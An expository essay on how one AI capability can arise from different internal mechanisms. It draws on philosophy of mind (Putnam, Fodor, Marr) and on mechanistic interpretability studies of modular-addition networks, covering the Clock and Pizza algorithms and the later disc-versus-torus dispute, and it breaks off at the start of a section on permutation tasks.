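# The same AI capability from different internal mechanisms

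## What it means for one capability to have several mechanisms

A capability is something an AI system can reliably do over a stated range of tasks and conditions, such as adding whole numbers or translating from French. A mechanism is the organised set of internal parts and steps that produces the system's answers. Two systems can have the same capability but different mechanisms, and because most tests check only answers, the difference can go unnoticed. This matters because the mechanism affects what a system will do with inputs that nobody has tried. Philosophers of mind faced a similar problem decades ago when they asked whether pain or hunger could be the same state in creatures with very different brains.

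Take two programs that add two-digit numbers. One holds a table of every sum from 10 + 10 to 99 + 99, which comes to 8,100 entries if 23 + 34 and 34 + 23 get a line each. Given two numbers, it fetches the matching entry. The other program does what children learn at school: it adds the units, writes down the last digit, carries the ten if there is one, moves a column to the left and repeats. On a test of two-digit sums both score 100%. Then someone types in 123 + 456. The column program returns 579, and the table program returns an error, because the table has no such entry. (Philosophers have imagined entire minds on the table's plan, but arithmetic is enough to begin with.)

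A smaller program could store only the answers to the 200 questions on the test. It would also score 100%, but nobody would say that it can add two-digit numbers, because the score covers only those questions. The full table and the column program both have the capability, at least for two-digit numbers, through different mechanisms.

### A definition of capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the old idea that a person can do something if she would succeed on trying. They adapt this to models by proposing that a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, across the task's questions, its output is reliably a success whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing the task.

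The evaluator first has to fix what counts as a question and what counts as success. For two-digit addition, a question is a pair (x, y) and success is the output x + y. Background conditions are anything around the model that can vary, such as the wording of the prompt. The definition requires the model to succeed "reliably", which excludes luck, but only under *some* favourable set of conditions, because a model may fail with one wording and succeed with another, much as an expert on vases may misjudge a forgery in bad light without losing her expertise.

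The clause about direction excludes coincidence. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to reply 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but the model hasn't added the numbers. Harding and Sharadin propose testing for such cases by changing the input in two ways. The output should change when the problem changes, as when 23 becomes 24, but stay the same when only the wording changes, as when "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" They say that a model that passes both checks "tries" to add, without claiming that it has intentions. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail the checks and measures success on the rest.

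The most common practical worry here is that a model has memorised the test questions. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers were using to test causal reasoning. Its score on that set was therefore poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

The full addition table, by contrast, can add two-digit numbers by this definition. Its output changes to 58, as it should, when 23 is changed to 24, and it is right on all 8,100 pairs. Harding and Sharadin similarly accept that someone who had memorised every Ming vase in existence could fairly be said to detect Ming forgeries. They also restrict the test to inputs that the model could meet in use, so a failure on 123 + 456 does not count against a claim about two-digit sums. The definition therefore allows one capability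 to have several mechanisms. Harding and Sharadin let an evaluator rule this out by adding a requirement about internal computation to the definition of success, but then the table fails by stipulation and no experiment has shown anything new about it.

More recent engineering work uses a looser notion. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of test items that share similar conditions. On this view, one failed item proves little, since ambiguous wording or an error in extracting the answer may have caused it. This approach handles noise well but does less to rule out coincidence, because memorised answers can produce a very stable pattern. Test scores also omit information contained in the full record of a run. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined transcripts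 from tests that had become too easy to separate the leading models, and still found signs of differing capability. In some domains, these signs were in the models' written reasoning and tool use.

### Pain, hunger and money

Multiple realizability is the thesis that different lower-level mechanisms can give systems the same higher-level property. Each such mechanism is a realizer of the property. Philosophers first used the thesis to argue against the view that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, in the way that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy.

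Hilary Putnam argued in *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967 as "Psychological Predicates") that a defender of the view that every mental state is a brain state would have to find one physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that could not occur in any creature incapable of pain. Putnam granted that evolution might have produced such a state, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals have nearly the same structure although they evolved from different kinds of cells. But because the view covers every mental state, one exception would refute it. If octopuses and mammals both get hungry, and the physical state that accompanies hunger differs between them, then hunger is not a brain state. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists. A defender could still declare "state A or state B" to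 be a single physical state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

Putnam offered this as an argument from plausibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes the claim that a mental state could have different realizers from the claim that existing creatures in fact have different ones. The possibility alone is enough to show that hunger is not identical to one brain state. For AI models, the two addition programs show that different realizers are possible, but how often they actually occur is an open question.

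Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its place in a system of states. The system is specified by how probable each next state and output is, given the current state and input, regardless of what the system is made of. His octopus and mammal therefore share a functional organisation despite their different chemistry, whereas the addition programs differ in organisation even when they run on the same computer. Putnam called it a truism that similar behaviour gives some reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. For the addition programs, even the inference to similar organisation fails, because two-digit sums are too narrow a sample of behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam went further in 1988, arguing that systems in different computational states can share a mental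 state.

Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from the mind to every science above physics. His example was Gresham's law in economics, usually put as "bad money drives out good". The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve handing over strings of wampum or dollar bills, or signing a cheque. A physical description that covered all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or". Reducing economics to physics needs a law of the form S ↔ P, where S is "is a monetary exchange" and P is one physical kind. The description would instead give S ↔ (P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ), and Fodor doubted that any law of physics would mention such a list. He accepted that each exchange is a physical event but denied that the category "monetary exchange" matches any category in physics.

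Fodor also explained why generalisations about such categories have exceptions. A rule that whatever has property S also has property T may be generally true, but it will fail wherever some realizer of S has no lawful connection to any realizer of T. For example, the column program follows the rule "Whatever adds two-digit numbers also adds three-digit numbers", but the table program doesn't, and only the mechanism shows why. Fodor would keep the rule despite the exceptions, since a separate category for each realizer would leave nothing general to state. His argument doesn't determine how many exceptions are too many. Jaegwon Kim, whose objection concerns what such categories can predict, favoured separate reductions for each type of physical structure.

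McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that studying one mechanism can help explain a capability even if other mechanisms could produce it. A pawn in chess can be a piece of plastic, an icon on a screen or a coconut in the sand, so its material and shape don't make it a pawn. Yet an observer who had to work out the rules by watching would learn something from seeing that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape. If the pieces were coconuts, that clue might be missing. Whether the details of one realizer help depends on whether people can interpret them, not on how many other realizers are possible. McGrath and Russin apply this point to both brains and artificial networks.

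### Levels of description

Whether two systems use the same mechanism depends on how much detail the comparison keeps. The usual scheme for describing a system at different levels of detail comes from the vision scientist David Marr and has three levels. The top level describes what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, it uses to get from one to the other. The bottom level describes the physical device.

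Addition fits the scheme well. At the top level, it is a mapping from pairs of numbers to numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7, and it obeys rules such as 3 + 4 = 4 + 3 whether the numbers are written in Arabic, Roman or binary notation. A shopkeeper's till adds prices rather than multiplying them because the order of the goods should not affect the bill, and the bill should be zero if the customer buys nothing. Many algorithms compute this mapping, and each can run on many devices.

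| Level | Table program | Column program |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes | Sums of two-digit numbers | Sums of whole numbers |
| How it computes them | Use the pair of numbers as an address and fetch the entry | Add digits from right to left and carry |
| What carries it out | A computer chip, or a clerk with a printed booklet | A computer chip, or a child with a pencil |

A child and a till that both carry digits from right to left use the same algorithm on different hardware. The two programs on one laptop run different algorithms, even though they share the hardware. Algorithms that agree in ordinary use tend to fail in different ways at their limits, so failures are good evidence about the middle level, the algorithm.

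An earlier version of the scheme suits neural networks better. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four levels, with an extra one between algorithm and hardware where the algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. In a neural network, the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, fit naturally at that level. Networks with different weights can implement the same algorithm, and networks with the same weights can run on different chips. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and weights, regardless of hardware.

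### Looking inside a network

The two programs are easy to compare because a person wrote them and another person can read them. Nobody writes a language model's weights by hand, and listing them all explains very little. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the parts and methods that researchers use instead.

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers by adding to them. The layers are built mainly from two kinds of component. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that at the equals sign in "23 + 34 =" the model can use information from the 34. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each position separately.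 After the last layer, the model produces logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities and picks the next token. The numbers computed inside the network for a particular input are called its activations.

A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that reproduces most of the network's behaviour on some task. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find one. They can often train a second, small program to read a fact off the network's activations, but this shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A clever enough device might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it.

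Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher switches off a component and measures how far performance drops. The results can be hard to interpret because one unit often helps represent several things, and removing it disturbs all of them.

Activation patching is more precise and takes three runs. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher first gives the model "The capital of France is" and stores the activations. The second run uses "The capital of Germany is", and the model answers Berlin. In the third run, the researcher repeats the Germany prompt but replaces one component's activation with the value stored from the France prompt. If the answer moves towards Paris, that component carries information the model uses to answer. A researcher could do the same with sums by storing the activations for 23 + 34, then running 23 + 44 with one stored value swapped in. If the answer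 moves from 67 to 57, the component carries the tens digit of the second number or something that depends on it. Researchers repeat this over many components and inputs before they claim to have found a circuit.

### Three verdicts

Suppose two models get the same score on an addition test without relying on memorised questions. One might draw three conclusions from this.

- They have one mechanism. Both follow the same procedure, perhaps with different weights, as when two programmers write column addition in different languages.
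- They have two mechanisms for one capability. The procedures differ, and both succeed reliably over the whole stated range. The table and column programs stand in this relation for two-digit numbers.
- They have two capabilities under one label. The models agree on the test but part elsewhere in the range that people use the label for. If "can add" means "can add whole numbers", the column program can add and the table program can do something narrower.

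The same pair of programs appears under two of these verdicts because the stated range changed, although the programs did not. Whether two systems share a mechanism also depends on the level of description. Hardly any two systems match if they are described in enough detail, while a coarse enough description makes all correct adders match. The question therefore has a definite answer only when both the range and the level are specified, but that answer is then a matter of fact.

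The two cases also require different evidence. An evaluator can find two capabilities under one label by asking new questions from the label's full range, without examining the models' internals. Correct answers within that range can't distinguish one mechanism from two, because both hypotheses predict them. To distinguish them, the evaluator has to intervene on the network or use inputs hard enough to make the procedures fail in different ways.

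## Reverse-engineered networks for modular addition

In small networks trained on modular addition, researchers can intervene on nearly every part and check every possible input. Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. With a modulus of 12, 8 + 6 = 2, just as six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

Several features of the task make these networks unusually easy to interpret. With a modulus of 59 there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so a researcher can record what every component does on all of them. One attention layer and one MLP layer are enough to learn the task. Mathematicians understand modular addition well, so researchers have some idea of what to look for. Each number also enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits to carry and nothing to indicate that 5 comes between 4 and 6. Any order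 the trained network gives the numbers therefore came from training.

### The first full account

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, gave the first full account of how such a network gets its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models, to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all its training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

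A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies, showed that the trained network's embeddings consisted almost entirely of waves of six frequencies, out of a possible 56. Later parts of the network made significant use of only five. For each of these five, the network represented a number a by the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w depends on the frequency. Those are the coordinates of a point on a circle, so the numbers from 0 to 112 lay around five circles in five different orders. The attention and MLP layers combined the points for a and b into the point for a + b. Each candidate answer c then received a logit close to a weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

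One circle is enough in principle, since cos(w(a + b − c)) is highest at the right answer, but its margin over a wrong answer can be tiny. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right one. At frequency 35, that answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves clearly separates the two answers.

Nanda and colleagues used ablation to test whether the network actually uses the waves found in it. They removed frequencies from the logits one at a time and measured the loss, the error score that training reduces. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the discarded part had been slightly obscuring the answers.

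They then trained four more networks from different random starting weights. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from one network to the next. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces these differences to the random starting weights. But the algorithm was the same. Nanda and colleagues also varied the depth, modulus and amount of training data, and found variations of the algorithm in every network that they trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and that generalised to unseen pairs. The networks seemed to share one mechanism, carried out with different weights.

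Within a single network, the mechanism changed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs, much like the table program. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its results on both training and unseen pairs barely changed, but removing the key frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs, because the general procedure was gradually replacing the memorised answers. By pass 14,000, weight decay had removed most of what remained of the memorised solution, and accuracy on unseen pairs had jumped. The training score alone would not have revealed the change, because it was 100% both before and after. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated internal measures of progress, such as the effect of removing key frequencies.

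*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the neurons in the MLP layer produce the values the algorithm needs.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza. Both begin with the same circular embedding. For a modulus p and a frequency k, the network places the number a at

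E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p.

With p = 12 and k = 1, w is 30°, the angle between neighbouring hours on a clock face.

The Clock adds the two angles. Since the network holds coordinates instead of angles, it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

These give the coordinates of the point for a + b. To score a candidate answer c, the network multiplies them by the coordinates of c and adds the results:

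cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The logit is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. The network needs no separate step to compute the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the same point. The difficult step is the first, where the network has to multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because it scales the information it moves by weights that depend on the inputs.

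The Pizza takes the average of the two points instead. By another pair of identities, the midpoint is

(E(a) + E(b))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The first factor sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle, and the second points along half the summed angle. Halving the angle can make sums with the same answer point in opposite directions. For example, 2 and 14 are equal modulo 12, but half their angles are 30° and 210°. Each answer therefore corresponds to a line through the centre, and the network has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. The areas closest to each line are pairs of opposite slices, hence the name.

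Absolute values remove the difference between the two sides. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Taking t as half the summed angle, the size of the midpoint's horizontal coordinate minus the size of its vertical coordinate comes to about |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)). The same step on axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. Comparing these values with the coordinates of c, as the Clock does, gives the Pizza logit:

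|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

No step multiplies one input by the other. An MLP layer's basic operation is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layer can compute an absolute value by adding two ReLUs, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the inputs lie on a circle at 240° and 180°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). The Clock adds the angles to get 420°, which is 60° after a full turn, the position of 2. The Pizza finds the midpoint (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at 210° and 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling 210° also gives 420°, so the answer is again 2, but every logit is 0.87 times its Clock value.

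For 1 + 7, the inputs lie at 30° and 210°, on opposite sides of the circle. The Clock adds these angles to get 240°, the position of 8. The Pizza uses the midpoint of the inputs, which here is the centre of the circle, so its extra factor is cos 90° = 0 and all twelve logits are zero. The pairs 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have the same midpoint but different answers, so the midpoint can't determine the answer.

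| Sum (mod 12) | Clock: right answer | Clock: next best | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms therefore predict different weak spots.

### Model A and Model B

Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59 and trained their networks on 80% of the pairs. Their Model B was a standard one-layer transformer. In Model A they fixed every attention weight at the same constant, so that attention could only add the two embeddings together and could not multiply them. Both models answered every pair correctly. Model A turned out to be the Pizza network and Model B the Clock network. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two labels, but the measurements leave no doubt about which is which.)

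The first measurement, gradient symmetricity, tests whether the two inputs play the same role. The researchers compute how a small change in each input's embedding would alter a given logit, then take the cosine similarity between the two directions of change, averaged over many cases. In a Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so changing either one has the same effect and the similarity should be close to 100%. In a Clock, the inputs multiply each other, so the effect of changing a depends on b. The Clock formula gives a similarity of cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37%, close to the ideal for a Pizza. Model B scored 33.36%, so it is clearly not a Pizza, but it fits the Clock only loosely.

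The researchers use their other measurement, distance irrelevance, to detect the Pizza's extra factor. They take the logit of the right answer for every input pair, then divide its variation among pairs with the same difference a − b by its variation over all pairs. The ratio is 0 if the difference completely determines the logit and close to 1 if it has no effect. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

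Zhong and colleagues also removed everything from each model's embeddings except one of its several circles. Model A's overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The researchers then checked how well each formula reproduced Model A's logits for all 59 candidate answers to every pair. On each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula's figure is high because the two formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)). A short calculation shows that the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza network.

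A single circle gives the right answer only a third of the time, so the full model corrects the errors by running several copies of the algorithm in parallel on circles of different frequencies. Two inputs that lie almost opposite each other on one circle usually lie closer together on another. Model A's three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two inputs that differ by 10, the Pizza factor is 0.03 on the frequency-3 circle, where the signal for the answer is very weak, but 0.93 on the frequency-17 circle, which therefore determines the answer when the logits are added. With all three circles and nothing else, Model A reached 91.4% accuracy, while Model B reached 100%.

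Model A had three further circles, whose arrangement suited the pairs that the main circles handled worst. Early in training one such network, removing a circle of this kind lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In the fully trained Model A, removing all three lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles form early to compensate for the main ones' weaknesses and that weight decay later makes them largely redundant.

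### From Pizza to Clock

Models A and B differ only in their attention, so Zhong and colleagues built networks between them by replacing each attention matrix M with αM + (1 − α)J, where α is the attention rate and J is a matrix of ones. The network is built like Model A at α = 0 and like Model B at α = 1. They trained many one-layer networks with randomly chosen values of α and kept only those that reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, so accuracy could not distinguish the remaining networks.

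Among the networks with circular embeddings, those with a low attention rate were mostly Pizzas and those with a high rate mostly Clocks, with a sharp transition between them. In wider networks, meaning those with longer embeddings, the transition happened at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the MLP layers more than attention, because each attention weight is still a single number. If so, a wide enough network should sometimes learn the Pizza even with normal attention. They trained networks eight times as wide as Model B at α = 1, and after several tries found one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%, a clear Pizza on both measures. So a network that can multiply its inputs won't necessarily do so. Some networks near the transition may be hybrids, with a Clock on one circle and a Pizza on another.

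The comparison of Clock and Pizza, however, describes only a minority of the networks that solved the task. Only 34.31% of the successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' criterion, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two, three and four layers. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or twisted three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the analysis of these networks for later. By contrast, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, call circular embeddings a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. They argue that weight decay favours circles because a circle needs only two dimensions, whereas spreading 97 answers as far apart as possible would take 96. Part of the disagreement may come from Zhong and colleagues' strict cut-off, which requires the main directions of the embedding to match pure waves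 almost perfectly. A network that narrowly misses it may still run the Clock or Pizza algorithm.

### How much the researcher decides

Few studies of larger models can offer evidence this strong. The researchers had access to every weight and every possible input, and they tested their accounts by removing parts of the network. The single-circle test is especially persuasive because the Pizza formula predicts which pairs will fail. A loose description of the network's behaviour would be unlikely to predict those failures correctly.

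The researchers nevertheless chose which descriptions to test. Showing that the Pizza formula fits Model A better than the Clock formula does not rule out a third description that covers both models. They also chose how to sort the networks. As a rule of thumb, Zhong and colleagues treat a distance irrelevance below 0.4 as typical of a Pizza and one above 0.4 as typical of a Clock, with no third category. They also identify the Pizza by the pattern in its logits, whatever circuit produces it. They prove that the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) appears whenever a network combines the waves of its two inputs symmetrically by addition alone. Quite different arrangements of neurons can therefore count as Pizzas, and the number of algorithms depends partly on how the researcher distinguishes one from another.

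Careful interpretations in this field have failed before. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount how one group extended the Clock into a general algorithm meant to cover other operations too, such as combining two reorderings of a list. Stander and colleagues then reverse-engineered networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different kind of circuit.

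The small size of the task also limits what these studies can show. *Modular addition without black-boxes* objects that Zhong and colleagues described the MLP layer by listing its behaviour on every input, which would be impossible for a task with many more inputs. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took much manual work on a problem that a single circuit solves, while larger models use many circuits for harder problems. Neither study can show how often a language model trained on vast amounts of varied text would learn one mechanism or another.

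Zhong and colleagues claimed in 2023 that networks trained on the same data to the same perfect accuracy can learn qualitatively different algorithms, and that small changes in architecture or starting weights can determine which one they learn. If so, modular addition is one capability with at least two mechanisms. McCracken and colleagues, and Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, have since challenged this claim, arguing that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm.

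## When two networks count as running the same algorithm

Two papers challenge the distinction between Clock and Pizza at different levels of description. In May 2025, McCracken and colleagues accepted that the two circuits differ but argued that both carry out the same, more general procedure. In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, went further and argued that the trained networks hardly differ even in detail.

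### A shared template

The general procedure takes its name from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets a person replace one large modular sum with several small ones. Suppose the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13, and the task is to add 50 and 51. These numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 7, so the answer must leave 3. They leave 11 and 12 when divided by 13, which add to 23, so the answer must leave 10. Each small sum narrows the answer down to a coset, meaning the set of all numbers with a given remainder (3, 10, 17 and so on for the first sum, and 10, 23, 36 and so on for the second). The only number from 0 to 90 in both cosets is 10, so that is the answer.

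The theorem can't split a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, so McCracken and colleagues loosened the idea of a coset. They start from what they call a simple neuron. Before the ReLU, its value is the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, both of the same frequency f:

cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂)

Here n is the modulus, and the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the waves sideways. With n = 11, f = 3 and no shift, the first wave has its peak value of 1 at the number 0. Its value is 0.84 at 4 and 7, 0.42 at 3 and 8, and negative at the other six numbers. The five numbers with positive values are neighbours when we go round the circle in steps of four, in the order 3, 7, 0, 4, 8. They form an approximate coset, a set of numbers to which the neuron responds similarly but not identically. Ordinary cosets are a special case. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, for example, the wave has exactly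 the same value for all numbers that leave the same remainder on division by 6. Networks trained with that modulus tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is then a template whose details can vary. The network uses a few frequencies, and for each one it has neurons that respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer. Adding up their outputs gives every candidate some support, but only the right answer gets full support at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. By their formula, when the modulus is 59, five random frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the right answer leads every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus a thousand times larger, 11 are enough. The number of frequencies in their trained networks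 also grew roughly logarithmically.

McCracken and colleagues compare the template to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of points by visiting the nearest ones first. Programmers can implement the search with different data structures, and the resulting machine code may look very different. Similarly, McCracken and colleagues allow that "very different" Clock and Pizza circuits can compute the waves. On this account, modular addition still has two mechanisms at the circuit level, but only one at the template level.

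How much the template explains depends on what it excludes. It excludes a lookup table, and it fits badly with networks that have one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, because these learn all the available frequencies (29 for a modulus of 59). Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. But their definition of an approximate coset sets no useful limit on its size, and they acknowledge that any wave-shaped neuron satisfies their main theorem about cosets. The theorem therefore adds little to the observation that the neurons are wave-shaped.

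That observation has good support. In networks made only of MLP layers, the researchers could replace the neurons in every layer with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy on unseen pairs. In transformers, simple neurons described the first layer well, but later layers also needed waves in a + b.

McCracken and colleagues place their template at Marr's top level, which describes what a system computes. But a description at that level would only be "adds modulo n". The template also describes how the network finds the answer, so it fits better at the middle level, as a coarse description of an algorithm.

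### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and ask what shape their values form as a and b vary. Write θₐ for 2πfa/n and θ_b for 2πfb/n. If a neuron's two phases are equal, its value is

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ.

The inputs appear only in the two brackets, which are the same for every neuron in the group. So two numbers determine the values of all the neurons, however many there are. Those numbers are the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs of inputs they fill a disc. If the phases differ, the inputs can't be grouped into the same two brackets for every neuron, and the values depend on four numbers: cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. These give a's position on one circle and b's position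 on another, and two independent circles make a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

Under the theorem, the group forms a disc if the phases match perfectly and a torus otherwise. The theorem assumes that the neurons are simple and that both phases follow the same distribution over a continuous range. The result depends mostly on the first assumption, because a simple neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, so the product that the Clock requires cannot occur before the ReLU. The theorem also has no middle category, so a group with slightly mismatched phases counts as a torus, although in practice it would look almost like a disc.

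The phases matter because of what the ReLU does to the neuron's value. A short calculation shows that the useful part of the output, the part that varies with the sum of the inputs, is proportional to

|cos((θₐ − θ_b + φ₁ − φ₂)/2)| · cos(θₐ + θ_b + φ₁ + φ₂).

When the phases are equal, the first factor is the Pizza's extra factor, which shrinks to zero for inputs on opposite sides of the circle. If the phase difference varies evenly across many neurons, that factor averages to a constant. The combined logits then follow the Clock formula, even though no part of the network multiplies the two inputs. Unlike a torus network, a disc network should therefore perform poorly on opposite inputs on any one circle.

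To see which shapes occur, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, on the Pizza and Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had released in 2023. They took one frequency from each network. In both, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation. That figure is also consistent with a Clock, whose values need only two directions, but a Clock's points would form a ring, and the points in both networks filled a disc.

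For comparison, the researchers trained two designs without attention. One adds the embeddings of a and b before the MLP layer, and the other places them side by side.

| Design | How it combines the embeddings | Usual shape in the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | Adds them | Disc |
| Constant attention ("Pizza") | Adds them with fixed weights | Disc |
| Trainable attention ("Clock") | Adds them with weights that depend on the inputs | Disc |
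| MLP-Concat | Places them side by side | Torus |

They then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. If a neuron's phases are equal, that pair lies where a = b, once the numbers are reordered to suit the neuron's frequency. The two attention designs gave very similar patterns. The statistical distance between their distributions, which would be zero if they were identical, was 0.02 to 0.03, while each was at least 0.17 from MLP-Concat.

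So the designs do differ, but the difference is between MLP-Concat and the other three. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat it as minor because a simple projection, adding the coordinates of the point for a to those of the point for b, turns the torus into the disc. They suggest that networks may share one universal shape or simplified versions of it. But this projection creates the Pizza's weak spot, because it sends every pair of opposite points to the centre of the disc. In MLP-Concat, activity was almost equally strong for all inputs. If weak spots are evidence of a mechanism, disc and torus networks have different mechanisms, and the original claim that modular addition has at least two mechanisms still holds, though with different examples.

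### Whether this explains the 2023 measurements

Zhong and colleagues distinguished Clocks from Pizzas with two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares the effects of changing each input, and distance irrelevance is low when the logits depend on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated both measures for their own networks, using every combination of two inputs and an answer. MLP-Add and MLP-Concat were near opposite extremes on both. The researchers conclude that the measures detect whether the two phases differ, which fits the calculation above. High distance irrelevance therefore doesn't prove that a network multiplies its inputs, since a torus network would have it too.

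The paper's tables don't support its claim that the two attention designs are "very close to each other" on all measures. The distance between the designs was 0.775 on gradient symmetricity, labelled a very strong difference, and 0.208 on distance irrelevance, labelled moderate. Networks with trainable attention ranged widely between the extremes, and some were indistinguishable from networks with constant attention. The experiments also used different learning rates and weight decay for the two designs, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

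Networks with trainable attention also still do some multiplication. A few of their first-layer neurons combined the simple form with a wave in a + b, which requires a product. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention here as a weak extra source of non-linearity. A pure disc is also hard to reconcile with Zhong and colleagues' single-circle test, in which the accuracy of their Clock network did not depend on a − b.

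The new results seriously weaken the claim that the 2023 networks ran two unrelated algorithms, since the supposed Clock has the Pizza's disc in its first layer. But the measurements still hold. Trainable attention seems to move networks by varying amounts along a range with the pure Pizza at one end.

### One network, two descriptions

A related dispute concerns networks that learn to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange a row of five cards, and doing two in a row always has the same effect as doing a single one. The network receives two rearrangements and has to identify that single equivalent. The order matters, unlike in addition. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same task, trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and tests on the other 8,640, which combine the same rearrangements in new ways.

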